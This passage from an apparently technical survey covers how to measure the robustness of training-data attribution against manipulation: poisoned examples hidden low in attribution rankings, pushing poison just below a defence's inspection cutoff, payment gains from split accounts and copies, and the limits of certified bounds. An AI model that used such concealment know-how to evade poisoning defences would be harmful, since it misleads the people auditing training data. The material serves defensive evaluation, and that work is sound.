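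Some substitutes estimate the effect of removal by calculation. *Bergson* includes MAGIC, which tracks how a small change in one training example's weight would carry through every step of training, and SOURCE, which approximates this by dividing the training into a few segments. Both account for the whole training process, unlike scores computed only from the finished model. The library estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. That sum is wrong for copies, as it was for the two poisoned examples in the least-squares fit.

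The tail-patch score is simpler. The evaluator takes the finished model, trains it a little further on the examples that an attribution method ranks highest, and measures how much the model's output changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a version of this score and checks it on only four test texts, by retraining from scratch without the highest-ranked 20, 50 or 100 examples.

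Tail-patching is a poor way to measure resistance to manipulation, even if it works fairly well on unmanipulated data. One small training step on an example changes the loss on a test text by an amount proportional to the gradient dot product between them, so an attack that raises the dot product also raises the tail-patch score. The unmatched gain would be near 1, and the attack would seem to have increased the example's real effect even if full retraining showed no increase.

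According to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026), researchers also judge attribution scores by how well they work in applications, such as detecting hallucinations, tracing facts and selecting training data. An evaluator can run these tests before and after an attack and report how much performance drops, which may be all that a user of the application needs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* argues that agreement with retraining does not guarantee better fact-tracing, because retraining is itself noisy. When attribution scores determine payments, however, a fact-tracing test cannot show whether a provider's income rose more than its contribution.

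### Measuring how well harmful data hide

An attacker who hides a poisoned photograph is not seeking payment, so the evaluator needs to measure how far the photograph falls in the attribution ranking and how much work it takes to find it.

Suppose an attacker plants 10 poisoned photographs among 10,000, and their attribution scores for the model's wrong answer all rank in the top 20. An inspector who checks the 20 highest-scoring photographs finds every one. The attacker then redesigns the poisoned photographs to score low, and they rank between 900th and 2,400th. The inspector now has to check 900 photographs to find the first and 2,400 to find them all. At ten seconds each, the full search takes nearly seven hours instead of about three minutes. In a random order, the inspector would expect to reach the first after about 909 photographs and the last after about 9,092. The ranking is therefore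 little better than a random order for finding the first poisoned photograph, but it still shortens the search for the rest.

Researchers usually report the share of poisoned examples that an attribution method places within a fixed top portion of its ranking. Panda and colleagues planted biased instructions in a language model's fine-tuning data. Their method, f-INE, placed more than 60% of them in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and the 20% expected by chance. These instructions were not designed to evade attribution, so the figures only show how well the methods find poisoned examples that nobody has tried to hide.

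The fixed part should match what the inspector will examine. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarise text, passes only the 20% of training examples with the largest influence to a filter that examines their content. An attacker who knows this only has to push the poison just below that cutoff. Poison at the 21% mark would escape the defence completely, but an average rank would hardly show the change.

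The evaluator also has to check that the hidden poison still works. If the poison's attribution score falls to a tenth of its original value while its real effect falls by half, the unmatched gain is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, against a target that is again 1. Part of the fall in score reflects the weaker effect, and the rest is concealment.

The final measure comes from retraining the model. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) removes a fixed number of the highest-ranked examples and retrains the model on the rest. If the harmful behaviour disappears, the method has succeeded even if some poison remains, as happened with Witches' Brew. The evaluator should also count the clean photographs removed.

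### Measuring the gain from false identities

Splitting a provider's collection between several accounts doesn't change the photographs, so the trained model is the same and the real gain is exactly 1. The evaluator can therefore skip retraining and divide the provider's total payment after the split by its payment before, with a target ratio of 1.

Testing with only two accounts is not enough, because a provider's gain can grow with each added account. In the *Quotient Semivalues* benchmark, which has eight providers, a provider under Data Shapley gained a factor of 1.37 with two accounts, 1.60 with three and 1.78 with four.

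A formula gives the gain exactly when the model works only if every provider takes part. Each of $n$ providers then earns $1/n$. If one of them opens $k$ accounts, there are $n+k-1$ accounts with equal shares, so its gain is:

$$\text{gain from splitting} \;=\; \frac{k/(n+k-1)}{1/n}\;=\;\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

For eight providers and three accounts, the formula gives a gain of 24/10 = 2.4. The measured gain of 1.60 is lower because the eight providers in the benchmark could partly replace one another. An evaluator can use the formula to find errors in the test program before running it on real data. *Quotient Semivalues* did this for two to six accounts, and its measurements matched the formula to three decimal places.

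A payment rule can pass a splitting test because it ignores data quality, as a flat payment per example does. When one provider mislabelled some of its data, the flat rule still paid it 98% of what it earned with honest data, whereas Data Shapley paid it 57%. A splitting test therefore needs to be paired with a test that uses bad data.

The evaluator should also check whether manipulation lowers the scores of providers who did nothing, as the shell company attack that Lee and colleagues describe can. A direct test is to regroup everyone else's data, leave one such provider's data unchanged, and check that its score stays the same. *Quotient Semivalues* reports a broader figure, the total difference between the actual payments and those the payer would make if it knew the true owners. In its test with near-copies, this figure fell from 0.162 to 0.015 as the payer required closer similarity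 before merging examples.

### Upper limits from certified bounds

An attack gives a lower bound on how far an attacker can move a score. A certified bound is a proven upper limit on how far any change of a given kind and size can move it. The most an attacker can achieve with such changes lies between the two.

Li, Li and Chen compute bounds of this kind in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*. Their intervals cover every training set within a certain distance of the real one.

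The Wasserstein distance measures how much a provider has changed the training set. It is the least total movement needed to turn the original set into the changed one, with each photograph's movement weighted by its share of the set. If a provider owns 10% of the photographs and moves each by 0.5, the distance is at most 0.05. The same bound holds for a provider who owns 1% and moves each photograph by 5, so a certificate for distances up to 0.05 covers both attacks.

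For small shifts, the interval has a simple form:

$$\text{score}\;\pm\;\epsilon L$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest shift allowed and $L$ is the sensitivity, the most the score can change per unit of shift. Suppose two photographs score 0.30 and 0.45, and both have a sensitivity of 2. For shifts up to 0.05, the intervals run from 0.20 to 0.40 and from 0.35 to 0.55. They overlap, so the ranking could reverse. For shifts up to 0.03, they run from 0.24 to 0.36 and from 0.39 to 0.51. They don't overlap, so the ranking is certified. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the shift, so it is unreliable for large shifts.

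Removing one of $n$ examples shifts the training data by at most the greatest distance between two examples divided by $n$. For models with a strictly convex loss, such as regularised logistic regression, Li, Li and Chen prove that an interval allowing for a shift of this size contains the result of retraining without the example, as long as the squared terms are negligible.

That proof does not extend to deep networks, where a small change in the data can lead training to a quite different solution. Li, Li and Chen therefore bound the TRAK score, which treats the trained network as fixed. The bound shows how steady the score is, but not whether it is close to the real effect.

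If we measure how far a training photograph's features move by ordinary Euclidean distance, the resulting intervals for its TRAK score are too wide to use. This is because TRAK multiplies the training and test photographs' features in each direction and divides by the variance in that direction. Suppose there are two directions with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and the test photograph has features (1, 0.01). Moving a training photograph by 0.1 in the first direction changes its score by 0.1 × 1 / 1 = 0.1. Moving it by 0.1 in the second changes the score by 0.1 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 10. A bound based on Euclidean distance treats these moves as the same size, so it has to allow for a change of 10 even when the photograph moves only in the first direction.

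Li, Li and Chen instead divide each move by the standard deviation of the data in its direction. The two moves now have lengths of 0.1 and 10, and each changes the score by 1 per unit of length. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this rescaling raised the share of certified pairs from 0% to 68.7%. The sensitivity fell from about 77 million to about 1 million, but the two figures use different units of length.

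The text does not state the largest shift for which the 68.7% figure holds. A developer would need that limit to check whether the guarantee covers a particular attack, by measuring the attack's altered photographs with the new distance and comparing the result.

The guarantee leaves out several kinds of manipulation. It is defined for a photograph that stays the same while the training data around it shift, so it shows how far other people's alterations can move the club's scores. A provider that alters its own photograph also changes the features being scored. A step in Li, Li and Chen's proof supplies a limit for that case, if the rest of the calculation stays fixed:

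$$|\text{change in score}| \;\le\; \sqrt{SI(z_{\text{test}})}\;\times\; d$$

Here $SI$ is self-influence and $d$ is the new distance between the photograph before and after the change. The test photograph in the example has a self-influence of 2, so a change with a length of 10 can move the score by at most about 14. The score actually moved by 10, which is within the limit. A payer can take little reassurance from this, because the change to the photograph was no larger than 0.1 in ordinary terms.

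The guarantee also has an exception for unusual test photographs. Their self-influence can be very large, so the algorithm caps it at twice the highest value in the training set. The cap makes their intervals narrower than the theorem requires, so the proof no longer applies to them.

The guarantee does not cover false identities. If the garden splits its collection between two accounts, the photographs stay the same and the shift is zero, but its payment can still rise. Copies can also get around the guarantee. Ten extra copies of one picture barely shift a training set of 10,000, and each copy's score may stay inside its interval, but the provider is paid for all of them.

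The guarantee also does not protect providers from a dishonest developer. The calculation starts from the features the trained network produces, so a developer who releases a different network changes the features and the scores without altering any photographs. The intervals around the new scores could be just as narrow. Because the guarantee only bounds how far the training data can move a TRAK score, it does not cover a developer who invents the scores, chooses convenient test cases or, with Data Shapley, chooses a convenient performance measure.
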